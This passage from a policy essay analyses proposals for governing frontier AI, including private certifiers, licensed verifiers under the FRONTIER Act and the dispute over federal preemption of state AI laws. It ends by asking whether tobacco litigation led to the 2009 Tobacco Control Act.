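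Ball suggests that a certifying body could pass safety information between developers, who risk breaking antitrust law if they share it directly. This would suit interlinked risks particularly well, since the body might notice that attackers blocked by A were turning up at B. But the hospital patient would lose the claim against a certified developer and be left with claims against the app maker and the hospital. Certifiers might also compete by being lenient. Ball includes measures to prevent this, but companies that choose their own certifier have a reason to choose a lenient one. Ball also concedes that developers of open models can't guarantee many of the safeguards, because users can remove them.

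*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes that each AI company be required to buy oversight from a private regulator licensed by the government. The government would set the outcomes it wanted and judge the regulators by their results, so officials would need to know less about the technology. Results are difficult to judge when the goal is to prevent a rare catastrophe, because a poor regulator could look excellent for years.

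A bill now in Congress would use a similar arrangement for the largest developers. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire a licensed verifier. The verifier would see unredacted records and report at least every six months on whether the company was managing catastrophic risks adequately. If a model it had verified proved unsafe, the verifier would lose its licence unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. The bill would also protect verifiers from lawsuits after a catastrophe unless a victim proved wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. This protection may be necessary to persuade anyone to do the job, but it means that the threat of losing a licence, rather than the threat of damages, would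 have to deter careless verification almost entirely.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, relies more on government in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and government power to block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. The waiting period would bind every American frontier developer, so it addresses racing directly, which no lawsuit against one company can do. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", and a large developer can afford evaluators more easily than a start-up can. The power to block training could also be misused, a danger Anthropic knows from its dispute with the Defense Department.

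Senate negotiators have discussed combining some of these designs. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, their draft would give developers a duty to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophes, and let the government block the release of unsafe models. Companies could challenge a block in federal court. As of mid-September, the draft was unpublished and the negotiators still disagreed over who should run the safety tests.

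### The fight over preemption

The Senate draft would also override, or preempt, state AI laws. As of early December 2026, Congress had passed no statute that did so. Efforts to add a ban on state AI laws to the 2025 defence bill failed, as Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) had anticipated. Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

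In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override a statute like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law. Under *Loper Bright*, judges would decide that question without deferring to the commission. Pressure can still lead a state to change its law without a ruling. In May, before any court had ruled on the suits by xAI and the Justice Department, Colorado replaced its law with a weaker one based largely on notices.

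The main bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It followed a June draft that would have displaced state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July text covers fewer subjects, but its preemption section has no end date. It would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning catastrophic risk disclosures, outside audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as targets. The word "new" is odd because SB 53 has been in force since January, and lawyers would certainly argue over it.

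The bill would let states keep laws of general application, rules for businesses that use AI, protections for minors and rules for their own purchases of AI, so ordinary tort suits in this field would probably survive. But it bars any state "order, or other requirement" in the three areas, and in the tobacco case *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), the Supreme Court held that damages awards can count as state requirements. A developer could argue that a verdict for failing to hire outside testers imposes the kind of duty the bill bars states from imposing. The plaintiff would answer that negligence law applies to everyone, not just AI developers.

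Even a clause that preserves tort suits may not save every claim. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver argued that her 1987 car should have had an airbag. The Supreme Court rejected her suit 5–4 because the federal safety standard had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint, although the statute said that compliance did not exempt anyone from common-law liability. If federal AI rules gave developers a choice of safeguards, a jury might likewise be unable to hold a developer liable for not choosing a particular one.

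Court-ordered redesign is also at risk. States could still use consumer protection law to regulate companies that use AI, as long as they imposed no substantive obligations on developers concerning the development, training, evaluation or release of models. In a settlement like Meta's, the exception for minors would protect age checks and parental controls for teenagers. But because OpenAI both develops and deploys ChatGPT, a judge's order to retrain the model for adults might be blocked.

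The federal rules would be stronger than the state ones in several ways. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, first for up to 45 days and then for renewable 90-day periods, with penalties of up to $10 million a day. An order would normally cover modified versions, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly acted with them. It would not stop a stranger who had already downloaded an open model. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of such a risk, which could prevent a repeat of June's withdrawal under export controls.

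A more immediate problem is that the bill would displace state rules as soon as it became law, while large developers would have up to a year to publish a federal safety framework, and the verification duty would start even later. Illinois's first audits, due in 2028, might never take place. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned of such a gap between state and federal rules. Until the federal rules took effect, if they ever did, victims could still bring negligence, product liability and consumer protection claims. But they would lose the incident reports and published promises that help prove those claims, and nobody would enforce a common minimum standard across developers.

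Supporters of federal preemption want one national standard in place of what Representative Scott Peters, quoted by Jay Obernolte's office, calls a "fifty-state patchwork". Uniform rules suit interlinked risks, but the case for preemption is weaker for frontier models than for most products. Only three states have detailed laws for frontier developers, their requirements overlap heavily, and a developer that sells one model nationwide will usually follow the strictest rules.

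More than 200 state legislators, including 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, asked Congress in June to remove preemption from the draft, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but judged it harmful on balance because of its sweeping preemption.

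On 19 November Trahan proposed a compromise called floor preemption, under which federal law would set a common minimum and states could keep more protective laws. This would leave states room to experiment, but judges would have to decide which laws are more protective, and a law with stricter audits but weaker incident reporting could be judged either way. Democrats take control of the House in January, when a new Congress begins and unpassed bills lapse, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act unless Congress passes it first.

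### Did tobacco lawsuits produce the 2009 Act?

Defenders of litigation often argue that it prompts legislation, so even a poor remedy may lead to a good statute. Tobacco is the usual example. For about four decades after the first suits in the 1950s, cigarette companies defeated nearly every smoker who sued. In 1994, Mississippi became the first state to sue for the cost of treating sick smokers. Leaked documents and discovery revealed what the companies had known about addiction, and the states' cases ended in a settlement in 1998. The Justice Department sued the companies in 1999, and in 2006 a federal judge found that they had deceived the public for decades.

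In June 2009 President Obama signed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, which gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) power to regulate how tobacco is made and marketed. In the Act's findings, Congress cited the 2006 judgment as evidence that the companies were still marketing to young people. This is unusually direct evidence that a lawsuit influenced a statute. Congress also preserved smokers' product liability claims, so FDA regulation supplemented the courts.

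The sequence doesn't prove that Congress needed the lawsuits to act. The agency tried to regulate cigarettes in 1996, before the settlement, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that Congress had not given it that power. The agency then needed a statute whether or not anyone sued. Philip Morris, the market leader, came to support regulation, and its rivals complained that limits on advertising would protect its lead. The House passed a similar bill in 2008, but President Bush threatened a veto, and the Act became law only after that year's election. It came eleven years after the 1998 settlement, which may even have slowed Congress by making the problem look solved.

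Litigation does not always push Congress in the same direction. Despite decades of asbestos suits, Congress never created the national compensation fund that the Supreme Court had asked for. When cities sued gun manufacturers over shootings, Congress responded in 2005 with a law that protects the manufacturers from most such suits.
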